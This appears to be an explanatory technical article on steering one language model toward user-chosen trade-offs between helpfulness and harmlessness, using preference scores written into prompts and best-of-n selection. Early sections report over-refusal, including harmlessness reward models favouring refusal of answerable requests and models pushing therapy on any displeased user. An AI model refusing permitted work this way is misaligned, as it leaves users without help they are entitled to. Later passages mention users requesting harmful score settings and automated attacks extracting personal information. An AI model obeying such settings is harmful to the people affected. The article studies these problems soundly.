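# Steering one language model with preference scores in the prompt and best-of-n sampling

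## The problem of serving different preferences with one model

Alignment tries to make a language model's behaviour match what people want, but people want different things, and the same person may want different things from one request to the next. Score-conditioned fine-tuning and best-of-n sampling both address this problem. Score-conditioned fine-tuning trains a model so that users can choose how it balances qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers score each training response on those qualities and write the scores into its prompt. After training, users can change the balance by writing different scores into the prompt. Best-of-n sampling is a second step that works with this or any other model. The model generates n responses to one prompt, and a separately trained scoring model picks the one to return.

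### Helpfulness against harmlessness

An *objective* is a quality on which people judge a response. Much of the evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict goes back to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), for which the AI company Anthropic collected two separate sets of human judgments. For one set, paid workers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The team then trained scoring models, or *reward models*, on these choices. Reward models that had learned mainly one quality did much worse than chance on the other.

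Much of this is due to refusal. "I can't answer that" is about as harmless as a response can be and is easy to learn, but it helps nobody. Bai and colleagues had this problem early in their project, when many of their models recommended therapy or professional help to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on the Anthropic data, some on helpfulness judgments, some on harmlessness judgments and some on both. They tested the models on XSTest, which contains requests that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. The harmlessness-only models scored the right response higher about 99% of the time when the request should be refused, but only about 6% of the time when it should be answered. Training on both kinds of data did not reliably fix this.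 Of the responses that at least one single-objective model scored correctly, the mixed models scored only 57% correctly on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These were small models, from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families. Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models cope better with the mixture, so some of the interference may fade with size, though a larger model still can't determine how much a particular person cares about each objective.

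In some cases, hardly anyone would dispute how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses the question of how to become a serial killer, where the fuller answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The balance is harder to judge for ordinary requests. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) reviews studies in which safety training led models to refuse benign or ambiguously worded requests, and others in which the same words were harmful in one situation and innocent in another. For example, a nurse and a distressed teenager could type the same question about a drug.

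In standard training, the developer chooses the balance between preferences. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, describe the usual procedure as a commitment to one average preference, which the model cannot adjust when a user's priorities differ. The average also hides disagreement. Bai and colleagues, for example, agreed with their workers' judgments about 63% of the time.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, point out that users often don't know what balance of preferences to ask for, for example when they want advice on a sensitive political topic, and that the right balance changes with the prompt. They use a small network that reads the prompt and proposes the balance. Users then don't have to supply the numbers, but the method still needs a model that can act on whatever numbers the network proposes.

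### The basic terms

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues a model's training on prompts paired with example responses. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and fine-tuning raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the example response, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how well the response meets an objective. Developers usually build one by adding an output that produces a single score to a language model, then training it on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. They train it on the assumption that a person prefers the first response with probability 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second responses. A lead of one point then corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points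 to 88%. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and two reward models can use different ranges.

*Objective weights* are non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to one and represent how much each objective matters to a user. The *weighted sum of rewards* is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where rᵢ is the score for objective i and wᵢ is its weight. The scores need to be on a common scale, because otherwise the objective with the widest range can dominate the sum even when the user gives it a small weight.

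The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that an outcome that maximises a weighted sum lies on the front if every weight is above zero. If a weight is zero, the outcome may not lie on the front, because the sum ignores improvements on that objective.

### A toy example

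Suppose a user asks about the dose of a common painkiller. Before any of the training discussed here, the model gives one of four responses. The probabilities and the scores (from 1 to 5) are invented.

| Response | Probability | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal | 0.4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| B: cautious partial answer | 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| C: full answer with warnings | 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
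| D: full answer without warnings | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

With equal weights, C is the best response, but the model produces it only one time in ten. A response drawn at random averages 3.4 on the weighted sum, with 2.8 for helpfulness and 4.0 for harmlessness, so the model is too cautious for most users.

The Pareto front consists of A and C. B is not on it because C is more helpful and equally harmless, and D is not on it because C is equally helpful and less harmful. No set of weights makes B the best choice in this toy example, though B may look like a sensible compromise. Real assistants do produce responses like B. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, calls general information that offers nothing specific to act on "partial compliance" and counts it as a kind of refusal in its user study.

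If w is the weight on helpfulness, C scores 4 + w and A, the refusal, scores 5 − 4w, so A wins only when w is below 0.2. A user who puts all the weight on helpfulness gives harmlessness zero weight, so C and D tie at 5 even though C is plainly the better response.

Real models can change their answers in the same way. Lee and colleagues trained one model to read the weights for its objectives from the prompt, then asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. It listed deer, ducks, elk and others when all the weight was on helpfulness. When the weights were equal, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws, licences and equipment. It refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness.

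### What the other methods cost

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using human preferences as the reward signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used this approach to produce InstructGPT. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between responses, use it to score the language model's responses, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model.

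*Direct preference optimisation*, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs with a simple loss function. The loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, using the starting model as the baseline.

Neither method, in its basic form, lets the user adjust the balance between objectives. The obvious extension is to run RLHF with a weighted sum of the objectives as the reward, but each set of weights then needs its own training run. Weights in steps of 0.1 give 11 combinations for two objectives and 66 for three. Coarser steps save money but risk missing the balance a user wants, since a small change in preference can change the best model considerably. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem. Its multi-objective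 version, one of the methods compared in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also needs one trained model per set of weights.

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of reinforcement-learning runs to one per objective. Each run starts from the same pre-trained model and maximises a single reward. To serve a user who weights helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3, the method multiplies every parameter of the helpfulness model by 0.7 and every parameter of the harmlessness model by 0.3, then adds the results. It is a little surprising that averaging two networks works. The team's explanation is that the shared starting point keeps the parameters close enough together for the blends to perform well.

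The averaged models came close to matching separate runs. On news summarisation, Rame and colleagues measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where less is better, and got 0.367 for the averaged models against 0.340 for one run per weighting. On summaries of Reddit posts, the averaged models were slightly ahead, at 1.176 against 1.186. But Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, found that separate runs consistently beat averaging on their assistant task. Shi and colleagues showed mathematically that, under the most common penalty for drift, the best model for a mixture of objectives need not be one of the averages. They instead blend the models' next-token predictions, which still requires training one model per objective and running all of them for every token.

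Yang and colleagues wanted to train just one model, without reinforcement learning, and estimated that this would take about a tenth of the GPU hours of separate RLHF runs. That was a strong argument for supervised fine-tuning in 2024. It is weaker now because two groups, He and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, have used reinforcement learning to train a single model that reads objective weights from the prompt, so reinforcement learning no longer requires a separate run for each weighting. Supervised fine-tuning still has the simpler training procedure, but experiments are needed to determine whether it steers as well.

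### Scores first, then selection

In the two-step pipeline, reward models first score every response in a training dataset on each objective. The developer then writes these *preference scores* into the matching prompt as plain numbers, each after a marker that identifies its objective, and fine-tunes the language model on the result. In the toy example, the prompt for a bare refusal would include the scores 1 and 5, and the prompt for a full answer with warnings would include 5 and 4. The model learns what kind of response goes with which scores, so bad responses are also useful as examples of what earns low scores.

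For each new question, the prompt includes *requested scores*, which are the levels the response should reach, such as 5 for helpfulness. A user's preferences are weights on the objectives, such as 0.5 for how much helpfulness matters, so they must be converted into requested scores. The model then generates several responses to the same prompt, the reward models rate each one, and the system returns the response with the highest weighted sum of ratings.

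If the training has succeeded, requesting scores of 5 and 4 on the painkiller question should raise the probability of C above the original 0.1. C still isn't certain, so the *obtained score*, the one a response actually receives, can fall short of the requested one. Selection gives the system several chances to find C, but it can only choose among responses that the model has produced.

Giving users this control also lets a malicious user request harmful scores, such as 5 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which every method that conditions a model in this way shares, and recommend extra checks and filters.

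### Three meanings of "rejection sampling"

The literature attaches the phrase "rejection sampling" to three procedures, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about cost.

*Strict rejection sampling* draws responses until one passes a fixed acceptance test. If the test for the painkiller question requires a score of at least 4 on both objectives, only C passes, and the untuned model needs ten draws on average to produce it. The number of draws has no upper limit.

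*Best-of-n sampling* generates a fixed number of responses and returns the highest-rated one, even if all of them are poor. Bai and colleagues call this rejection sampling. They generated several responses, most often 16, and showed the one that a reward model scored highest. The extra sampling made these models slower to talk to. Workers complained about this, and the team raised their pay.

Yang and colleagues use *training-time filtering* to mean using reward models to choose which generated responses enter the next round of fine-tuning. Their filter keeps a response if it exceeds the threshold on at least one objective. With both thresholds at 4, it would discard B and keep A, C and D. A flat refusal survives because its harmlessness score is above 4.

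Even specialists confuse the meanings of "rejection sampling". Liu and colleagues describe the rejection sampling in Rewards-in-Context in one passage as a filter for further training, and in another as a step during inference, when the finished model answers users. The first description matches the original procedure. A reader who relied on the second would expect Rewards-in-Context to need several draws for every answer, when it needs only one.

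## Fine-tuning a model on responses labelled with their scores

Score-conditioned fine-tuning changes the training data but not the training method. Only the few extra tokens that record the scores in each prompt steer the finished model.

### Labelling the data

For Rewards-in-Context, Yang and colleagues took about 160,000 prompts with responses from the Anthropic data and scored every response with small, publicly available reward models. They then normalised the scores to put them on a common scale, subtracting the dataset's average score for each objective and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. An average response has a normalised score of 0, and a response one standard deviation above average has a score of 1.

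Suppose the four painkiller answers from the toy example, in their original proportions, were the whole dataset. Helpfulness averages 2.8 with a standard deviation of 1.66, so a full answer's score of 5 becomes (5 − 2.8)/1.66, or 1.3. Harmlessness averages 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.10. Answer C, the full answer with warnings, gets 1.3 for helpfulness and 0.0 for harmlessness. Answer D, which leaves out the warnings, gets 1.3 and −1.8, and the refusal gets −1.1 and 0.9.

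The scores follow the user's question, each after its own marker, which can be a meaningful name or an arbitrary label. A further objective adds only one more marker and number to the prompt, so it costs little. The response comes next, and training minimises this loss:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log π_θ(yᵢ | x, r₁, …, r_N, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the question, r₁ to r_N are the scores, yᵢ is the i-th token of the response, and π_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to that token. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss with the scores added to the model's input. It is computed only on the response tokens, so the model doesn't learn to predict the question or the scores. The reward models compute all the scores before training starts.

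The model learns to use the scores because they make the response easier to predict, even though the loss has no term for steering. If we treat each of the four painkiller answers as a single token, the lowest average loss any model can reach on this data without scores is 1.28. Adding the helpfulness score to the prompt lowers the minimum to 0.19, because only C and D still share a label. With both scores, the label identifies the answer and the loss can fall to zero.

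Yang and colleagues ran this stage on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. It took 54 GPU hours.

### How to write down a score

Yang and colleagues round their normalised scores, which range from about −4 to 4, to one decimal place, giving roughly 80 possible values per objective. They suggest that using only a few whole numbers may make it harder for a model to extend the pattern to scores above those in its training data.

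Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) used such a list in *SteerLM*. Their method, developed at the chip company NVIDIA, rates responses on seven attributes, using whole numbers from 0 to 9: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. The label is a line of text just before the response, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9", with the other attributes in the same form. In a longer conversation, each of the assistant's turns has its own line.

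A higher score isn't always better in this format. Most users want toxicity at 0, and the right level of humour depends on the occasion. The team left out attributes such as hate speech and personal information, reasoning that nobody should want to increase them. They kept toxicity and violence because a game developer might want a nasty character.

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, write scores as tokens such as Helpfulness:5. Score-conditioned fine-tuning is the first of their method's two training stages. The scores are based on GPT-4's ratings. Harmlessness has only two levels in practice, because GPT-4 marked each response in the safety data as harmful or harmless. The main difference from Rewards-in-Context is that a prompt doesn't have to mention every objective. The training data includes prompts with one, two and three scores in balanced proportions,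 so a user can set helpfulness and leave the other objectives unspecified.

The results don't show which format is best, since the three teams used different models, data and tests. Every format allows many combinations of scores that the model has rarely or never seen. Seven attributes with ten levels each make ten million combinations, but SteerLM's main dataset has 48,800 conversations. Two normalised scores make about 6,500 combinations, but Yang and colleagues found that most responses cluster near the middle and few score well on both objectives. A model therefore has to generalise from similar scores. Writing the scores as ordinary numbers probably helps, because the model's original training included numbers and their order.

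### What the loss teaches

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the labelled data. Bayes' rule shows what those proportions are for a response y to a prompt x with score r:

p(y | x, r) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y) / p(r | x)

The first term on the right, p(y | x), is how common the response is in the training data for that prompt. The second, p(r | x, y), is the probability that this response receives score r. The denominator is the share of responses to the prompt that receive score r. It is the same for every response, so it only scales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

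If scoring is exact, a response always gets the same score, and p(r | x, y) is 1 for responses with the requested score and 0 for all others. An ideal model then reproduces the training distribution, filtered to the responses with that score. For the painkiller question, with the original 1 to 5 scores as labels, the probabilities are:

| Scores in the prompt | A: refusal | B: cautious partial answer | C: full answer with warnings | D: full answer without warnings |
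|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Helpfulness 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Harmlessness 4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Helpfulness 5, harmlessness 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The matching responses keep the relative proportions they had in the data. D was twice as common as C, so it is still twice as common when the prompt asks only for helpfulness 5. The answers then average 2.7 for harmlessness, well below the model's average of 4.0 when the prompt requests no scores. When the user leaves an objective unspecified, its scores depend on which responses match the rest of the request.

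Guo and colleagues asked a model that had completed both of their training stages how to hide money from law enforcement. When the prompt requested a score of 5 for both helpfulness and honesty but did not specify a score for harmlessness, the model listed offshore accounts, shell companies and other methods. When they also requested a 5 for harmlessness, it warned that hiding money this way was illegal and suggested lawful ways to manage wealth.

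Ordinary fine-tuning corresponds to the first row of the table. Guo and colleagues write it as a sum over all combinations of scores, each weighted by how often it occurs. A model trained this way produces good and bad responses in the same proportions as its training data, so developers usually remove the bad ones before training. Score-conditioned fine-tuning can keep them, because labelling them with their scores keeps them out of answers to prompts that ask for higher scores.

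The method also imitates a score level rather than maximising a reward. If a user requests helpfulness 3, the ideal model gives the cautious answer B every time, though B is not on the Pareto front. The ideal RLHF model instead gives each response a probability proportional to p(y | x) · exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drift. With the equal-weight sum as the reward and β at 0.5, the probability of C rises from 0.1 to 0.53, and a weaker penalty pushes it closer to 1. RLHF always makes better responses more likely relative to worse ones, whereas score conditioning makes a response more likely only if its score matches the request.

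Because the model imitates its data, if C is the best answer there, no request that the data covers will produce a better one. A user can still request 5 on both objectives, but no answer in the toy data has those scores, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0. The output then depends on how the network generalises, so the choice of scores to request matters.

Real training data also has far fewer responses per prompt than the toy example. The Anthropic data has two and Guo and colleagues' rated data has four, so a model is never trained on the full range of answers to a question at every score. It has to learn what a 5 for helpfulness looks like from thousands of other prompts. The Bayes' rule result is therefore the target of training, and only experiments can show how close a model gets to it.

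### Predicted labels in SteerLM

Bayes' rule also shows how sensitive the model is to labelling errors. Suppose the people rating the painkiller answers overlook D's missing warnings one time in ten and give it a 4 for harmlessness. A request for helpfulness 5 and harmlessness 4 should produce only C, but a model trained on these labels will produce D one time in six.

Dong and colleagues' main dataset had this kind of noise. It was Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people rated each response. Some raters misread responses or lacked the knowledge to judge them, and some were stricter than others. So the team first trained an attribute prediction model, a language model that reads a prompt and a response and writes the line of seven scores. It uses the same kind of next-token loss as the main training, but the response is part of the input and the scores are the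 target.

In the second step, this model relabels the data, always using the score to which it assigns the highest probability. Because it has learned from many raters, it should smooth out their mistakes and differences in strictness. It can also label data that never had attribute ratings, including 348,600 conversations from the Anthropic data. The third step is score-conditioned fine-tuning of a fresh copy of the base model.

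Dong and colleagues also claim that their labels cost about a tenth as much to collect as those for RLHF, because people rate each response once instead of comparing every pair. The saving is probably smaller, since a person who ranks four responses produces all six comparisons at once.

To find out what each part contributed, the team tested versions of a 43-billion-parameter model on 80 prompts. GPT-4 scored each answer alongside one from ChatGPT 3.5, and the team expressed each version's total score as a percentage of ChatGPT's. For the versions with attributes, they requested 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for every other attribute.

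| Training | Percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's score |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant data without attributes | 79.7 |
| With human-labelled attributes | 96.2 |
| With human labels, on the 3,400 samples of highest quality | 98.1 |
| With predicted attributes | 102.7 |
| With predicted attributes and two more datasets | 103.7 |

Bayes' rule would lead us to expect the jump from 79.7 to 96.2. The model without attributes imitates all of the Open Assistant responses, good and bad, but adding attributes lets it imitate the best ones on request.

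The next row gives less support to keeping poor responses. All 3,400 samples have the top quality score, so the quality label doesn't distinguish between them and the method is close to plain filtering. This version still scored 98.1, which is 1.9 points higher than training on all of the human-labelled data (96.2). Noisy labels may be the reason, since the models with predicted labels did better than either. Dong and colleagues report a 4.6-point gain from predicted labels, comparing a score of 102.7 with the filtered version's 98.1. Their final recipe uses all 48,800 conversations, and if the version that scored 102.7 did too, it is fairer to compare it with 96.2, which makes the gain 6.5 points.

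The last gain in the table, one point, is hard to interpret. When the team had GPT-4 judge the same answers again, its scores varied by only 0.2 points, but that doesn't show how much the result would change if they retrained the model. A further round of training on the model's own responses brought the total to 104.2.

These results are from 2023, and newer models have long since overtaken ChatGPT 3.5, the model used for comparison. The judge, GPT-4, was also known to favour long answers, and the final SteerLM model averaged 1,906 characters per answer, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT. The team estimated that SteerLM would beat ChatGPT 66% of the time based on GPT-4's verdicts, and 59% based on the choices of 12 human judges. Dong and colleagues call GPT-4's bias slight, but SteerLM's margin above 50% was 9 points with human judges, down from 16 with GPT-4. Length is less likely to explain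 the much larger difference between 79.7 and 96.2, though they don't report answer lengths for those two versions.

### Earlier work on conditional training

Labelling text with its properties and then requesting those properties is called *conditional training*. Keskar and colleagues used it in 2019 for CTRL, a language model trained on documents with control tokens in front of them. Decision Transformer (Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. It trains a sequence model on rewards, states and actions, then chooses actions by conditioning on a high reward. Quark (Lu and colleagues, 2022) used conditional training to make generated text less toxic.

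*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) moved the labels into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of general text. The team trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They scored every sentence, or every line of code, with an automatic tool and put a "good" token before those that scored above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" token. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following a Python style guide.

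On the first task, the average toxicity of the models' text fell from 0.0141 with standard pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training. These scores are a classifier's estimates of the probability that a text is toxic. Korbak and colleagues used the same classifier to label the training data and judge the results, so some of the improvement could come from text that the classifier misjudges.

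They also tested filtering, which removes documents that score below a threshold and repeats the rest until the model has seen the same amount of text. In theory, filtering and conditional training aim at nearly the same result, because asking the conditional model for good text should reproduce the part of the data above the threshold. But filtering gave better scores only on the Python task. On two of the three tasks, it also moved the model's output further from GPT-3's than any other method did. The team used GPT-3, a much larger model, as a standard for general ability. The likely reason for the difference is that the conditional model still learns about language from the text that filtering removes. However, filtering did better on a test of writing working code. Overall, these results support keeping poor examples more strongly than SteerLM's ablation does.

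Other results from the study are less encouraging for labels added only in fine-tuning. On the personal-information task, models trained with labels throughout produced 0.0013 detected items per character, compared with 0.0018 when labels covered only the second half of training and 0.0023 when they covered roughly the last tenth. Even a tenth of training is far more than fine-tuning usually gets. The late-labelled models were also easier to attack. When the team used another language model to search for prompts that drew out personal information, the fully labelled model leaked as much after ten rounds of attack as a late-labelled one did after one. Neither kind of model was safe, since their scores were still getting worse when the attacks stopped.

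Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested a similar idea on a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters. They scattered a tag across about 5% of positions in the unsafe passages of the pretraining data and never put it in safe text. The model learns to predict the tag along with the surrounding words, so a high tag probability indicates that the text is becoming unsafe. While generating an answer, the system keeps several possible continuations. At each step it discards the half with the highest tag probability and keeps the most likely of the others. Users therefore don't request a score.

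Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on harmless maths problems, which can accidentally weaken safety training, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The rate was about 8% for the model with tags in its pretraining data and about 30% for one with tags only in its fine-tuning data. The timing of the tags probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because the full recipe also included rewriting unsafe text in an educational style and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons. Those changes alone cut the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%.

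Maini and colleagues' results also support keeping bad examples in the data. A model trained only on the safest text complied with harmful requests 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on everything. If a developer fine-tunes a model on scored responses and later trains it on something unrelated, the later training may weaken the model's response to the scores, though Maini and colleagues tested a single safety tag rather than a scale.

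## Turning objective weights into scores to request

If someone cares mostly about helpfulness, the system has to convert their weights into scores to write into the score-conditioned model's prompt.

### What weights and scores measure

A user's weights show how much they care about each objective relative to the others. Weights sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. Scores rate a response on each objective separately, so a single response can score well on all of them. In the toy example, a user who weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally does best with C, the full answer with warnings, which scores 5 and 4. If the system treated equal weights as a request for medium scores, it would ask for something like B, the cautious partial answer, which is never the best choice under any weights.

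Changing the weights may also leave the best response unchanged. In the toy example, no response beats C at any helpfulness weight above 0.2. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 paper on this problem, in which Das and Dennis found that evenly spaced weights give very unevenly spaced points on the Pareto front.

The difference between a weight and a requested score matters most when the weight is zero. A zero weight means that the user doesn't care about an objective, but requesting the lowest score means asking for a response that does as badly on it as possible.

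Users could avoid the conversion by choosing the scores themselves, as they do in SteerLM, but they would need to know what the numbers mean and which combinations the model can produce. A normalised harmlessness score of 1.3, for example, means little to most people.

### The linear rule

The simplest conversion treats each weight as a fraction of the score range:

requested score = minimum + weight × (maximum − minimum)

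Yang and colleagues set the limits for their normalised scores at about −4 and 4. They got these limits by drawing 50,000 random numbers from a normal distribution and taking the smallest and largest, so that a few extreme responses in the dataset can't stretch the range.

With equal weights on two objectives, the linear rule sets the requested score for each to 0, which is the dataset average. A user who wants a response that is both helpful and harmless therefore asks for an average one. With three equally weighted objectives, each requested score falls to −1.3, so adding an objective lowers the requests for the other two even though the user still wants both.

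### Deriving a better rule

Yang and colleagues treat the conversion as an optimisation problem. Let zᵢ be the score on objective i, rescaled so that the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1. The aim is to maximise the weighted sum w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, but without some limit the answer would always be 1 for everything. They therefore assume that the achievable scores satisfy

(λ₁z₁)ᵖ + (λ₂z₂)ᵖ + … ≤ 1

where p is greater than 1 and the scaling factors λᵢ are at least 1. In the simplest case, every scaling factor is 1.

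The value of p sets how severe the trade-off is. With two objectives and p = 1, the limit is a straight line, so every gain on one objective requires an equal loss on the other. At p = 2 it is a quarter circle, so both scores can reach 0.71 together. Larger values of p move the curve closer to the corner where both scores are 1. At p = ∞ the limit is a square that includes the corner, so there is no trade-off.

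At the best point, the limit holds exactly, and no small exchange of one score for another can raise the weighted sum. The ratio of an objective's weight to the rate at which its score uses up the limit, wᵢ / (p·zᵢᵖ⁻¹), must therefore be the same for every objective. It follows that zᵢ is proportional to wᵢ^(1/(p−1)). Choosing the constant so that the zᵢᵖ add up to 1 gives

zᵢ = wᵢ^(1/(p−1)) · (Σⱼ wⱼ^(p/(p−1)))^(−1/p)

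The requested score is then minimum + zᵢ × (maximum − minimum). At p = 2, the formula simplifies to dividing each weight by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, that square root is 0.825, so the rescaled scores are 0.97 and 0.24.

Yang and colleagues used p = ∞ in their main experiments, where the derivation gives much less guidance. The solution there is zᵢ = 1/λᵢ, which doesn't contain the weights. With every scaling factor at 1, all users would get the same request, the maximum for everything. The team recognised this and chose scaling factors that depend on the weights. For N objectives, the resulting rule is:

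- if wᵢ is at least 1/N, request the maximum
- if wᵢ is below 1/N, request the fraction N × wᵢ of the range

This rule is a heuristic. The limit is supposed to describe what the model can achieve, which doesn't depend on the user's priorities. The rule still makes intuitive sense, because it requests as much as possible of whatever the user cares about most and relaxes the request for the rest.

With a range of −4 to 4, the three rules give these requests:

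| Weights | Linear | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1.66 and 1.66 | 4 and 4 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.4 and −2.4 | 3.76 and −2.06 | 4 and −0.8 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 |

The last row shows the problem with zero weights. In the toy data, helpfulness runs from 1 to 5 and harmlessness from 2 to 5, so a user who puts all the weight on helpfulness requests scores of 5 and 2. Those are the scores of D, the full answer without warnings. C is just as helpful and safer, but all three rules steer away from it.

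The p = ∞ rule has the opposite problem at equal weights. If scores follow a normal distribution, only about five of the 160,000 training responses would score 4 or more on a given objective, and probably none would on both, so the model would have to extrapolate beyond its training data.

### What the comparison of rules found

Yang and colleagues compared the three rules on their assistant task and on summaries of Reddit posts. The p = 2 and p = ∞ rules produced very similar fronts, and both beat the linear rule.

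The p = 2 rule may do better simply because it requests higher scores on every objective. Its rescaled scores are in the same proportion as the weights, just as they are under the linear rule, so its advantage can't come from a better balance between the objectives. The p = ∞ rule requests scores at least as high as the p = 2 rule's on every objective. The experiment therefore supports requesting high scores, but it doesn't show that the optimisation problem describes the model correctly.

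Even when two rules produce similar fronts, one can serve a given user better than the other, because they can place a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 at different points on the curve. To check the placement, one has to take the model's average score on each objective for a given set of weights and compute the weighted sum of those averages with the same weights.

Lee and colleagues did this for several methods on BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety training. Averaged over 11 weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, Rewards-in-Context scored 0.83, compared with 0.98 for rewarded soups and 1.32 for their own method, which uses reinforcement learning. At each method's worst weighting, the scores were 0.02, 0.29 and 0.76. On Reddit summaries, Rewards-in-Context and rewarded soups both scored 0.33. The conversion rule may explain some of the shortfall on BeaverTails, but the fine-tuning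 may too. Lee and colleagues also trained their own model directly on the weighted sum that the test measures.

### How obtained scores respond to requests

To turn zᵢ into a request, Yang and colleagues assume that obtained scores increase linearly with requested ones. They base this on a test of models conditioned on a single score, in which higher requests led to higher obtained scores. This result supports an increasing relationship, but not necessarily a linear one.

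The derivation works with any rising curve whose shape the developer knows. Suppose a request for 0, the middle of the range, achieved 70% of the possible improvement. With equal weights, the p = 2 rule aims for 71% on each objective, so the right request would be slightly above 0 rather than 1.66. Developers could measure the curve for their own model and correct the requests.

A test with one score also can't show whether requesting one objective affects the score on another. In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found signs that it does. They ran Rewards-in-Context on small Qwen3 models and reported cases where raising an objective's weight lowered its score. With harmlessness and humour as the objectives, the method did very well at weights of 0.5 and 0.6, but its curve then turned back towards worse results.

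If they used the p = ∞ rule, it may be part of the cause. With two objectives, the requested harmlessness score reaches its maximum at a harmlessness weight of 0.5. Raising the weight further only lowers the requested humour score, from 4 down to −4, so harmlessness improves only if the model writes safer responses when asked for less humour.

Another option is to keep numbers out of the prompt. *UC-MOA* (2025) uses a fixed list of tokens, each standing for a different utility function, a formula that combines the scores into one measure of value. The model doesn't have to interpret numbers, but users are limited to the preferences on the list. *UC-MOA* proves that each token leads to a trade-off on the Pareto front, but only by assuming that training has found the best behaviour for every utility function.

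### The shape of the trade-off

The p-norm limit is a guess about which combinations of scores a model can reach. In the toy example, the p = ∞ rule turns equal weights into a request for 5 on both scores. No answer has those scores, but the closest answer is C, which is the right choice. With weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, C is still the best answer, but the rule requests 3.4 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, which is closest to B. The rule uses only the weights and the range of each score, so it can't account for which answers are available.

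Some objectives hardly conflict. Yang and colleagues tested two pairs of positively correlated rewards. One pair was two reward models trained on very similar data (correlation 0.60), and the other measured the length and reading difficulty of summaries (correlation 0.35). Neither pair produced a clear front. The team suggests that the model learned to follow one score and ignore the other. Requests such as 4 and −4 also make little sense for qualities that usually rise together.

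Lee and colleagues found something similar with less closely related objectives. They scored Reddit summaries with two reward models, one for overall quality and one for faithfulness to the post, and the two scores were nearly independent. Many of the weightings they tested produced results that were worse on both objectives than those from other weightings. When objectives conflict this little, it makes sense to request a high score on both, whatever the weights.

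Weights can't describe some other trade-offs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, point out that weighted sums with fixed weights can't reach every point on a Pareto front that bends inwards. Suppose the toy example had a fifth answer, with 3 for helpfulness and 4.3 for harmlessness. It would be on the front because it is more helpful than the refusal and more harmless than C. But whatever the weights, either the refusal or C has a higher weighted sum, so the fifth answer would never be selected. Lu and colleagues address this by changing the weights during reinforcement learning. A user of a score-conditioned model could simply request 3 and 4.3, but this advantage of scores is lost if the system only accepts weights.

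*ParetoHqD* (2025) relies less on a formula. It represents a preference as a direction in the space of scores and fine-tunes on responses near the dataset's Pareto front that best match that direction, so the training targets are score combinations that real responses have achieved. The drawback is that the training data depends on the preference, whereas Rewards-in-Context can serve a new preference by changing a few numbers in the prompt.

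### Choosing weights for each prompt

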